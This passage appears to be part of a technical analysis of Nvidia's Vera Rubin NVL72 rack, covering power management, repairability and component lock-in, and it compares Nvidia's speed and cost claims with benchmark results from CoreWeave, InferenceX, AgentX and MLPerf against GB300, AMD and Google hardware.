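Max-P also leaves little power for the CPU. Two GPUs at full power take 4,600 of the Superchip board's 4,800 watts, so Vera gets 200, less than the 250 to 450 that Nvidia specifies. The board shifts power between its chips from moment to moment, so Vera can speed up when the GPUs are less busy. If Vera drew 450 watts for a burst of agent work, each GPU would be limited to 2,175.

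### Smoothing the power of synchronized GPUs

In a large training run, thousands of GPUs calculate together and then exchange results together, so their power draw rises and falls in unison, by megawatts across a site. These swings strain the electrical equipment and can break the grid operator's rules. The site also has to plan for the peaks, even if average consumption is much lower.

Capacitors in the power supplies can even out the fastest swings. Suppose a rack draws 220 kilowatts for 50 milliseconds while it calculates and 140 for the next 50 while it communicates. The average is 180. During each peak, the capacitors have to add 40 kilowatts:

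40 kW × 0.05 s = 2 kJ

They recharge during the dip, so the grid supplies a steady 180 kilowatts and the peak falls by 18%. But if the whole job stopped for 10 seconds and power use dropped by 80 kilowatts, they would have to store 800 kilojoules, 400 times as much.

Longer power swings therefore need other methods. In WWT's reprint of the launch post, Aubrey describes limits on how fast each GPU's power can change and software that adds or shifts work to keep consumption above a floor. Site-wide batteries handle grid events.

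Aubrey puts the rack's energy storage at about six times that of Blackwell Ultra. In an earlier post, Nvidia claimed 20 times more, and Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level* repeated this as a comparison with "the prior version". Both figures could be right if the larger one is a comparison with the original GB200 rack and the GB300 already stored more than the GB200.

Nvidia has published three results for smoothing:

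- Average power is about 10% lower, but only in comparison with earlier smoothing techniques, according to the July post on the GPU by Nvidia. Earlier methods may have kept power steady partly by using energy for no useful work, which stored energy makes unnecessary.
- Peaks measured over 50 milliseconds are about 20% lower. The post doesn't state clearly whether this comparison is also with earlier smoothing.
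- Peak power in the training of a language model on an NVL72 is 13% lower, ServeTheHome reported from Hot Chips.

### The claim of 40% more GPUs per megawatt

In January, Nvidia claimed its power management lets operators install up to 30% more GPUs within the same power budget. In July it raised the figure to 40%, with software called DSX MaxLPS that controls power across a whole site.

Smoothing alone can't achieve this. Room for 40% more GPUs requires each one's share of the peak to fall by 29%, and Nvidia reported a 13% reduction in training. The July claim, however, applies "at energy-efficient operating points", which suggests a lower power limit for each GPU. The two effects together come close:

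- Smoothing: 1 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 1.15
- Max-Q instead of Max-P: 220 ÷ 184 ≈ 1.20
- Both: 1.15 × 1.20 ≈ 1.37

Nvidia's Hot Chips figures for a 100-megawatt site, which assume MaxLPS, also support this. The roughly 40,000 GPUs they imply would fill 556 racks, leaving 180 kilowatts per rack for everything, including cooling and networks. A rack in Max-Q alone needs about that much. Without the 40% increase in GPUs, the site would have about 28,600 GPUs and 252 kilowatts per rack. That is enough for a rack in Max-P plus 15% for the rest of the site, so Nvidia is probably measuring the 40% increase against racks in Max-P.

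About half of the gain would therefore come from running GPUs below their maximum power, which several operators and AI labs already do with older GPUs. The site's output would also grow by less than 40%. If the lower limit made each GPU 8% slower, for example, 40% more GPUs would produce 29% more output. Nvidia calls the effect on performance "minimal" but doesn't quantify it. The operator also has to buy the additional GPUs, so the method is worthwhile where power is harder to get than hardware.

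### Repairs while the rack keeps running

Faults waste a lot of computing time because so many GPUs depend on one another. If a training job stops once every ten hours and loses half an hour each time to repeated work and restarting, it wastes 5% of the cluster's time. Nvidia has tried to reduce such losses in the GPU, the NVLink network and the compute tray.

The Rubin GPU tests itself while the customer's job continues, running checks when parts of the chip are idle. On the previous generation, a full health check took the whole node offline for hours, according to ServeTheHome. Rubin can also repair some faults in its on-chip memory while it is still in the rack.

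Technicians can replace a switch tray while the rack is running. Software reroutes traffic through the other eight trays, and the GPUs lose 11% of their NVLink bandwidth until the new tray is installed. According to manishklach, replacing a switch tray on the GB300 required a shutdown.

Compute trays are different, and the launch post is inconsistent about them. Aubrey calls them hot-swappable "without draining racks or interrupting active workloads" in one passage, but writes in another that technicians have to take a compute tray offline for maintenance. Both can be true only if "active workloads" means those on the other 17 trays, because a job that uses the tray's four GPUs has to move or stop.

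In DeepSeek-R1, for example, a tray's four GPUs hold about 14 of each layer's 256 experts if the experts are spread evenly over the rack. The other 68 GPUs have plenty of memory for these weights, about 21 GB, but the software must load them from elsewhere. If the rack is full of 100,000-token conversations, losing the tray would also erase about 320 KV caches. Recomputing them would take about 510 seconds of GPU time, or about 8 seconds if the remaining GPUs shared the work perfectly. The software can copy the caches before a planned repair, but after a sudden fault it can restore only those it had already stored outside the tray.

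Training jobs are harder to keep running. Unless the software can continue with fewer GPUs, the job has to restart from its last saved state with replacements. The new tray design mainly makes the repair itself faster, by up to 18 times according to Aubrey.

### Experience since September

Customers have been using the racks for only a few months. *Покупать физический сервер необязательно* (Jin, 2026) reported in October that Cognition runs work for its agent Devin on them. Patrizio reported at about the same time that CoreWeave had made the NVL72 available in its cloud. Nscale's first racks use Dell's version of the servers, the PowerEdge XE9812, according to Telecompaper.

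These deployments show that the racks can run customers' work outside Nvidia's laboratories and that more than one company can install them. But none of the operators appears to have published how often GPUs or trays fail, how long repairs take or how much power the racks draw in daily use, so the claims about reliability still rest on Nvidia's description of the design. The backplane deserves the most attention, because Blackwell's backplane had reliability problems and the new one also sends signals in both directions over each pair of wires.

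### Which parts a buyer can exchange

If Nvidia designed the parts to depend on one another, exchanging one should be impossible or make the system worse. Buyers can replace some parts easily and others not at all:

| Part | Can the buyer replace it? |
|---|---|
| Scale-out switches | Yes, Google uses its own network |
| BlueField-4, power and management modules | Yes, with modules of the same shape and connectors |
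| ConnectX-9 | Rarely, but Amazon has a version with its own Nitro network cards |
| Vera CPU | Not in the NVL72, but the NVL8 also works with x86 CPUs |
| Rubin GPU | Not in the NVL72 |
| NVLink 6 Switch and backplane | No |

Buyers had more freedom with the GB300, where the large cloud companies redesigned much of the front half of the tray. Now their modules have to fit Nvidia's midplane, cold plates and power connectors. Nvidia has said it will contribute the rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, and it promoted open rack designs again in October (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*). Sharing the designs makes it easier for other companies to build compatible parts, but doesn't give buyers another source for the chips.

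NVLink Fusion lets other companies connect their own AI chips to Nvidia's NVLink network. A company could use its own chip in place of the Rubin GPU, but only in a system designed for that chip, and it would still depend on Nvidia for the network.

If a part can't be exchanged, it is closely tied to the others, but that tie doesn't necessarily make the rack faster. The tie also helps Nvidia sell more chips per rack, so performance tests would have to show whether it has a technical benefit too. The NVL8 is the best place to start. Nvidia's June datasheet lists one version with a Vera CPU and another with x86 CPUs, both with the same eight GPUs and NVLink bandwidth. Any difference in speed would come from the CPU and its connection to the GPUs. But the datasheet lists no NVLink-C2C for either version, so the test might miss the benefit of the fast link and shared memory that Vera has in the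 NVL72.

In its NVL8 datasheet, Nvidia projects up to ten times the token throughput per megawatt of an eight-GPU Blackwell system, and training with a quarter of the GPUs. It projects the same two factors for the NVL72 over the GB200 rack. If both sets of projections are right, most of the improvement over Blackwell doesn't require the Vera CPU, the 72-GPU network or the new rack. The NVL72 could still be much faster per GPU than the NVL8, because the GB200 rack it is compared with already had a 72-GPU network. The NVL8 projection is also weak evidence, since it compares sparse arithmetic on Rubin with dense arithmetic on Blackwell and assumes a higher memory bandwidth that Nvidia has since abandoned.

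### Groq 3 LPX and the changed plans for Rubin CPX

Nvidia has planned specialized chips for both prefill and decode, but only the one for decode is in its current lineup.

The Groq 3 LPX, the platform's seventh chip, speeds up decode from a separate rack beside the NVL72. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a group of 40 racks of five types, which hold the LPX, NVL72 systems, additional Vera CPUs, storage and Spectrum-6 switches. As an independent company, Groq built its earlier chips around SRAM, on-chip memory that is much faster than HBM but holds far less.

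In August, Mitchell reported a test of the NVL72 and LPX together. Running Gemma 4 31B with a context of 100,000 tokens, the system produced 3,400 tokens per second, four times as many as the nearest alternative, according to Nvidia. A single Rubin GPU generating one token at a time could not reach that speed. If every token uses all 31 billion weights in NVFP4, the GPU has to read 17.4 GB per token, which limits it to about 1,100 tokens per second even before it reads the KV cache. Several GPUs sharing the model, or speculative decoding, could also exceed that limit, so the test doesn't show how much the LPX contributed.

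Nvidia had planned to use Rubin CPX for prefill. At 11,000 operations per byte of weights, a chip with Rubin's 35 petaflops needs only about 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth to run at full speed, a sixth of what HBM4 supplies. Nvidia therefore designed the CPX with GDDR7, the cheaper memory used in graphics cards, which also avoids the expensive packaging that HBM requires.

Nvidia first considered putting CPX chips either in the NVL72's trays or in a rack beside it. By February, the separate rack was the only option left, according to Chu and colleagues. A separate rack lets operators choose how much prefill and decode capacity to buy, and a fault in one rack doesn't stop the other. Nvidia was also exploring versions with HBM, because the price of ordinary memory had risen sharply and reduced GDDR7's price advantage. Rubin CPX is not among the seven chips and five rack types that Nvidia listed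 in July, so the NVL72's own GPUs still do the prefill.

The LPX complicates the case for codesign because Groq developed its architecture separately, and Nvidia added the chip ten weeks after presenting the platform as six chips designed together. If the LPX accounts for much of the speed in Mitchell's report, a specialized chip from outside the original design can also improve the system, provided the software divides the work well.

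## What measurements show about speed and cost

At launch in January 2026, Nvidia projected that Vera Rubin would cut the cost per token to as little as a tenth of Blackwell's. It also projected that 16,000 Rubin GPUs could train a ten-trillion-parameter model in a month, a job that would take 64,000 Blackwell GPUs. In tests on real racks since July, Rubin has outperformed Blackwell by a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to 30. Most of that range comes from the tests using different baselines and speeds per user, and measuring output per GPU, per megawatt or per dollar.

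### Why the speedup changes along the curve

Larger batches raise an inference service's total output (throughput), but they make each step take longer, which lowers the speed at which each user receives text (interactivity). In one configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising interactivity about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user, cut throughput per GPU by a factor of about 30, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

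Each system has a curve showing its best throughput at every interactivity. The curves have different shapes, so the ratio between two systems' throughput changes with interactivity.

In a simple model, each decode step takes a fixed time, for reading weights and waiting for the network, plus time that grows with the number of users. Suppose the old system needs 6 milliseconds plus 0.01 per user, and the new one needs 3 milliseconds plus 0.004 per user. To give every user 100 tokens per second, a step can take at most 10 milliseconds, so the old system can serve (10 − 6) ÷ 0.01 = 400 users.

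| Tokens per second per user | Time per step | Users, old system | Users, new system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 1,400 | 4,250 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 10 ms | 400 | 1,750 | 4.4 |
| 160 | 6.25 ms | 25 | 812 | 32 |
| 200 | 5 ms | None | 500 | – |

At 160 tokens per second, the new system serves 32 times as many users as the old one, even though no part of it is more than 2.5 times as fast. At that speed, the fixed part takes up nearly the whole step on the old system, leaving almost no time for users. An operator who needs that speed would benefit from the full gain, but a service that runs at 50 tokens per second would serve only three times as many users.

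Software updates also affect the results. In April 2026, Nvidia reported that the GB300 rack produced up to 2.7 times as many tokens on a DeepSeek-R1 test as it had six months earlier, on the same hardware. When a new rack is compared with year-old results for its predecessor, some of the apparent hardware gain therefore comes from software.

### CoreWeave's tenfold result

On July 21, CoreWeave published what it called the first measured performance of the NVL72. CoreWeave ran DeepSeek-R1 on single-turn requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At about 150 tokens per second per user, the rack produced ten times as many output tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack.

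Ibarra and colleagues examined the result two days later but could not independently verify the measurements. According to CoreWeave, both racks used NVFP4, speculative decoding, separate GPUs for prefill and decode, and experts spread widely across the rack. The Vera Rubin rack was a Dell engineering sample with no network connection to other racks, so the run tested the GPUs and the NVLink backplane but not the scale-out network.

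CoreWeave's GB200 results were from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues added July 2026 results from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's open-source benchmark suite. InferenceX normally counts only the power of the decode GPUs, so the team recalculated its figures to include the prefill GPUs, as CoreWeave's results did.

| Tokens per second per user | Rubin's lead per megawatt over GB200, 2025 software | Rubin's lead per megawatt over GB300, July 2026 software |
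|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Under 3 at low speeds | About 2 |
| 150 | About 10 | Between 2 and 4 |
| 200 | About 6 | About 4 |
| 300 | GB200 can't reach this speed | 5.4 |
| 350 | GB200 can't reach this speed | GB300 can't reach this speed |

At 150 tokens per second, the tenfold lead shrinks by more than half when the GB300 baseline runs current software instead of 2025 software. This comparison is more useful to a buyer, because anyone who buys a GB300 today would run current software on it.

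Ibarra and colleagues attribute the factor of 5.4 to the GB200 in their opening summary. It must belong to the GB300, because the factor applies at 300 tokens per second per user and their curve for the GB200 ends at 250.

At that speed, the GB300 is at the end of its curve. Rubin delivered 96,446 output tokens per second per megawatt, which puts the GB300 at about 18,000. SemiAnalysis's published figures imply that a Vera Rubin rack draws about 242 kilowatts and a GB300 rack about 153, including cooling. At those power levels, a Vera Rubin rack would serve about 78 users at once and a GB300 rack about nine.

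Where a curve ends also depends on software. In August, SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, a program that runs the entire decode phase as one continuous kernel. On eight Blackwell GPUs running the model GLM-5, it gave a single user 340 tokens per second, compared with 181 for the best conventional result on a GB300 rack. TileRT could serve only one request at a time, which made that speed expensive, but the test shows that Blackwell hardware can serve a user faster than its usual software allows.

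Rubin would probably have compared better on a different workload. Ibarra and colleagues expect its memory advantages to help more with models of several trillion parameters and with long agent sessions than with DeepSeek-R1 and 8,000 tokens.

### From tokens per megawatt to dollars

A megawatt of Vera Rubin hardware costs more than power alone would suggest. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* gives the formula for converting speed into cost:

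cost per million tokens = hourly cost per GPU × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per GPU)

The hourly cost covers the hardware, the data center and electricity. Ibarra and colleagues estimate it at $3.57 for a Rubin GPU, $1.84 for one in a GB200 rack and $2.36 for one in a GB300 rack. These are an owner's costs, and rental prices would be higher. At 350 tokens per second per user, they put Rubin's cost at $4.18 per million output tokens. Solving the formula for throughput gives:

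$3.57 × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × $4.18) ≈ 237 tokens per second per GPU

Rubin therefore costs 1.94 times as much per hour as GB200 and 1.51 times as much as GB300. Any speedup per GPU has to be divided by these factors:

| Speedup per GPU | Times cheaper than GB200 | Times cheaper than GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 13.2 |

If a Rubin GPU were twice as fast as one in a GB200 rack, its tokens would cost about the same. For its tokens to cost a tenth as much, it would have to be more than 19 times as fast.

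CoreWeave's result came fairly close to that against the old software. Rubin draws roughly 1.6 times as much power per GPU as GB200, so ten times the tokens per megawatt means about 16 times the tokens per GPU:

10 × 1.6 ÷ 1.94 ≈ 8 times cheaper

Ibarra and colleagues also arrive at nearly 8. On the day CoreWeave published its test, Nvidia was advertising "one-tenth the cost per million tokens" compared with GB200. Reaching that figure would require either a lower hourly cost for Rubin than SemiAnalysis estimates or a different operating point.

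A GB200 with July 2026 software cost about 1.5 times as much per token as Rubin at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and three times as much between 200 and 250. Rubin's lead over GB300 was about fivefold at 300 tokens per second. That lead is about the same per dollar as per megawatt, because Rubin's power use and hourly cost are higher than GB300's by nearly the same factor.

These results depend on hourly cost estimates, which change quickly. For measurements from May 2026, SemiAnalysis used hourly costs of $2.21 for GB200 and $2.65 for GB300. With those figures, Rubin's cost advantage over GB200 would be 20% larger, and its advantage over GB300 would be 12% larger.

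### The thirtyfold result for agents

On August 24, Nvidia announced much larger gains. In its own tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the NVL72 had up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack and up to 35 times lower cost per token. The tests used AgentX, a new part of InferenceX that imitates coding agents.

Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, describe how they built it from 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They replaced the text to protect privacy but kept the pattern of repeated passages, so that a system can reuse its caches as it would in real work. A replay runs like this:

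1. The test program sends the system a request with the recorded amount of context.
2. The system reuses whatever part of the KV cache it still has, computes the rest and writes an answer of the recorded length.
3. The program waits as long as the agent's tools took in the original session.
4. It sends the next request, which contains everything so far plus the new material.

Engineers repeat this with more and more sessions at once to trace the curve. Every system gets the same traffic.

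Because of the third step, AgentX doesn't measure the Vera CPU's main contribution to agents. A faster CPU can't shorten a recorded wait, and Koparkar acknowledges that the results don't yet include Vera's performance in running tools.

The sessions are long. SemiAnalysis gives a median input of 140,000 tokens for AgentX, but the median was 88,000 in the DeepSeek V4 runs that Quilici and colleagues published. In those runs, a tenth of the requests exceeded 272,000 tokens, and answers were short, with a median of 413 tokens.

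Nvidia's factor of 30 is for a speed of 160 tokens per second per user. With SemiAnalysis's power figures, that works out to about 47 times the output per GPU. The chip's peak rates can't account for a gap this large. Even at the bandwidth Nvidia announced at launch, Rubin's memory is only 2.8 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra's, and its dense four-bit arithmetic is 2.3 times as fast. The simple model above does predict such a gap when the older system is near the end of its curve.

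Long contexts lower the speed a GPU can reach, because reading each user's larger cache takes up more of every step. At 160 tokens per second per user, a step without speculative decoding can last at most 6.25 milliseconds. In that time, a GB300 GPU can read at most 50 GB. A Rubin GPU can read about 138 GB at the launch bandwidth of 22 TB/s, or 120 GB at the revised 19.2 TB/s. Part of each total goes to reading the GPU's share of the model's weights, which leaves less for the caches.

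Losing a cache also adds far more computation in a long session. A system that could keep every cache in AgentX would already have 99.2% of the median request stored, leaving only about 1,100 of 140,000 tokens to compute. A system that ran out of memory and lost the cache would have to compute all 140,000, about 125 times as many.

This happened abruptly when SemiAnalysis tested the 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs. With the weights loaded, the GPUs had room for caches totaling 3.25 million tokens. Throughput rose until about eight sessions were running. The caches then began to displace one another, and the share of input found in the cache fell below 10%, compared with a theoretical 95%.

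Rubin has the same 288 GB of GPU memory as the GB300, so GPU memory can't explain why it would avoid this problem for longer, but CPU memory might. A full Vera Rubin rack has 54 TB of CPU memory, about 2.6 times its GPU memory, while a GB300 rack with 480 GB per CPU has 17 TB, or 0.8 times. Quilici and colleagues found that moving caches to CPU memory works best when CPU memory is 1.5 to 3 times the GPU memory available for caches. If much of the gain came from the larger CPU memory, Vera did contribute, through its memory rather than its cores. Nvidia doesn't break down the factor of 30, so this is a guess.

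The result also depends on how the test measures speed. AgentX has one measure of interactivity that starts at the first token and another that includes the wait before it. Writing 413 tokens at 160 per second takes 2.6 seconds. If the first token took 5 seconds to appear, the whole answer arrived at an average of only 54 tokens per second. Quilici and colleagues noticed that some of Nvidia's Blackwell entries for another model, Qwen3.5, achieved fast writing by making the user wait longer for the first token.

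The choice of model matters at least as much. Nvidia's results for an older pair of systems, the GB300 rack and an eight-GPU server with the Hopper-generation H200, show how much the ratio can move:

| Test | GB300's lead per megawatt over H200 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out | Up to 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentX | Up to 15 |
| Kimi K3, AgentX | Up to 80 |

On the same benchmark, the same hardware led by a factor of 15 with one model and 80 with another. Rubin's factor of 30 with DeepSeek V4 Pro is therefore weak evidence of how far it would lead with a different model.

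Nvidia claims a larger gain in cost (35 times) than in throughput per megawatt (30 times), whereas in Ibarra and colleagues' analysis the lead in cost was no larger than the lead per megawatt. Both of Nvidia's figures are maximums and may come from different points on the curve. A cheaper Rubin or a more expensive GB300 would also produce this gap. With SemiAnalysis's May estimate of $2.65 for the GB300, for example, 30 times the throughput per megawatt works out to about 35 times lower cost.

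In August, Nvidia said the results were awaiting SemiAnalysis's review. Quilici and colleagues expected Rubin to join AgentX later that month. As of early December, SemiAnalysis doesn't appear to have published a reviewed result for Rubin.

Nvidia has since reported a smaller gain on another agent benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports more than ten times the throughput per watt of the previous generation. The test sends requests to a service through a standard programming interface, as a customer's software would, according to *Benchmark Suite Results* from MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf tests. Nvidia was helping to define the benchmark in April, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*.

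### Smaller gains in MLPerf Inference

The older MLPerf Inference tests set fixed limits on response time and accuracy. In the September 2026 round, v6.1, a DeepSeek-R1 result counted only if the system's answers reached 99% of the 16-bit model's accuracy. Vera Rubin took part for the first time in that round, in the preview category, which is for systems not yet generally available.

Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that Rubin reaches up to 3.7 times the throughput of GB300. Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists the individual results, which need adjusting for GPU count because two of the GB300 results come from 288 GPUs, while all of Rubin's come from 72. The last column of the table divides the speedup by 1.51, the ratio of the hourly costs.

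| Test and limit | Rubin, per GPU | GB300, per GPU | Speedup | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no time limit | 16,435 tokens/s | 9,393 tokens/s | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, at least 12.5 tokens/s per user | 16,332 tokens/s | 7,042 tokens/s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, at least 67 tokens/s per user | 9,066 tokens/s | 3,612 tokens/s | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, no time limit | 33.2 samples/s | 18.1 samples/s | 1.8 | 1.2 |
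| Qwen3-VL, answer within 12 seconds | 32.3 queries/s | 16.8 queries/s | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, answer within 1.5 seconds | 18.2 queries/s | 4.8 queries/s | 3.7 | 2.5 |

Qwen3-VL is a model that processes both images and text, and here it sorts products for an online shop. Nvidia's factor of 3.7 applies under the strictest time limit.

The speedup grows as the limits tighten, as it did in CoreWeave's test. With DeepSeek-R1, the 12.5-token requirement reduces the GB300's throughput by a quarter and Rubin's by less than 1%. Without a time limit, Rubin's lead is small, so a company that processes documents overnight would gain little by replacing a GB300 rack. The GB300's tokens would cost only about 1.2 times as much as Rubin's, and because Rubin draws about 1.6 times the power, it would produce only about 1.1 times as many tokens per megawatt.

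HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports a lead of 95% over GB300, which is in the middle of this range.

The comparison probably understates Rubin's eventual performance. Its software was new, while Nvidia's software improvements had made results up to 1.6 times better since the April round. Also, in the strictest DeepSeek-R1 test, Nvidia tuned the Rubin rack while Microsoft's Azure tuned the GB300. Even so, MLPerf gives better evidence than the tests with agents so far, because everyone followed the same rules and MLCommons published the results.

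### Training: up to twofold, against a projected fourfold

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality. These jobs are much shorter than a full training run. In the v6.1 round of November 2026, Vera Rubin completed all seven tests, and Nvidia (2026) compared each result with a well-tuned GB300 system of the same size. The last column adds the hourly costs from above.

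| Task | GPUs | Speed per GPU compared with GB300 | Cost of the run compared with GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 1,024 | 1.94 | 22% lower |
| gpt-oss 20B, pretraining | 64 | 1.6 | 5% lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining | 72 | 1.6 | 5% lower |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5 | About the same |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 72 | 1.5 | About the same |
| Qwen3.5 397B, reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4 | 8% higher |
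| DLRMv4, recommendations | 128 | 1.4 | 8% higher |

For DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia rounds the ratio of the two times, 8.03 and 4.14 minutes, to "2x". On most of the other tasks, Rubin finishes sooner than a GB300 but costs about as much per run. It therefore helps training customers who need faster results more than those who need to spend less.

DeepSeek-V3 gained the most and was the only task that Nvidia compared at 1,024 GPUs, or about 14 racks. Rubin's faster NVLink and scale-out networks may help more at that size. But DeepSeek-V3 was also the largest model in the comparison, so the table doesn't show how much of its larger gain came from the model and how much from the networks.

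The fourfold projection from January refers to Blackwell, not Blackwell Ultra. In the previous MLPerf round, the GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200. Even if that best case applied to DeepSeek-V3, Rubin's total gain over GB200 would be:

1.94 × 1.6 ≈ 3.1

On the other tasks, the same calculation gives 2.2 to 2.6. The projection also exceeds the ratio of the chips' peak rates, since Rubin's dense four-bit and eight-bit arithmetic is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell's. To replace four Blackwell GPUs, a Rubin GPU would have to spend a larger share of its time calculating than a Blackwell GPU does.

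Part of that could come from needing fewer GPUs, since a smaller group loses less time to coordination. On DeepSeek-V3, Rubin kept more than 97% of its efficiency when Nvidia increased the number of GPUs from 256 to 1,024. If Blackwell lost 3% of its efficiency between 16,000 and 64,000 GPUs, the factor would rise only from 3.5 to 3.6. The faster scale-out network could help more. The network cards in the Blackwell racks SemiAnalysis tested provide 0.05 TB/s per GPU, according to the firm, a quarter of Rubin's 0.2 TB/s. A training run that spends most of its time waiting for that network could therefore speed up by more than the arithmetic does.

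A fourfold gain is therefore possible for a model with ten trillion parameters, but no published test has used a model near that size. The largest Rubin result used 1,024 GPUs, a sixteenth of the number in the projection. Nvidia set its fastest DeepSeek-V3 time in the round with 10,240 GPUs in GB300 racks. Nvidia says newer software has shortened Rubin's times on three of the smaller tasks, but MLCommons has not verified those reruns.

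### AMD and Google on the same tests

AMD's current chip in these benchmarks is the MI355X, a rival of Blackwell that comes in eight-GPU servers. In MLPerf Inference v6.1, a cluster of 512 MI355Xs had the highest total throughput on DeepSeek-R1, both with and without the 12.5-token limit, according to HardverFokusz.hu. April's round had no AMD counterpart to Nvidia's largest systems.

That result sets a limit on Rubin's lead. To beat the 288 GPUs in GB300 racks without a time limit, AMD's cluster must have produced more than 2.7 million tokens per second:

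2,705,130 ÷ 512 ≈ 5,280 tokens per second per GPU

Rubin's 16,435 is 3.1 times that, so its lead per GPU over the MI355X is at most 3.1 times, or 4.1 times with the 12.5-token limit. An MI355X is also much cheaper to run, at about $1.50 per hour as implied by SemiAnalysis's figures. Rubin's tokens can therefore be at most 1.3 times cheaper without the limit and 1.7 times cheaper with it.

Quilici and colleagues' AgentX results offer an indirect comparison, because they cover AMD's chip and the GB300. On the model GLM 5.3, SemiAnalysis lists these results at three levels of interactivity:

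| | GB300, per GPU | MI355X, per GPU | GB300, cost per million tokens | MI355X, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest throughput | 17,187 tokens/s | 9,599 tokens/s | $0.037 | $0.043 |
| Middle | 9,535 tokens/s | 5,720 tokens/s | $0.067 | $0.073 |
| Lowest throughput | 5,558 tokens/s | 4,325 tokens/s | $0.115 | $0.096 |

Nvidia's chip was faster at all three points, but AMD's was cheaper at the last. Which company leads depends on the model and the software. At 90 tokens per second per user on Qwen3.5, Nvidia's systems were more than 20 times ahead when both companies used the same serving program. With Kimi K3, AMD's systems running the company's own software beat the GB300 on performance per dollar for answers that took 40 to 60 seconds. Quilici and colleagues attribute much of AMD's weakness to software tuned for short, single requests.

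Rubin's closest competitors are the MI455X GPUs in AMD's Helios rack and Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood. As of August, both were due to join InferenceX later in the year. AMD has published performance figures for the MI455X running the gpt-oss 120B model, according to Ibarra and colleagues, but Nvidia's list of MLPerf results has no Rubin entry for that model.

Google took part in November's training round. Schilling's headline for *MLPerf Training v6.1* was "Google hält Schritt" (Google keeps pace), although Nvidia had the fastest time on all seven tasks and was the only company with results for all of them. As of early December 2026, no public test appears to have run the same language model on a Vera Rubin rack, a Helios rack and an Ironwood pod.
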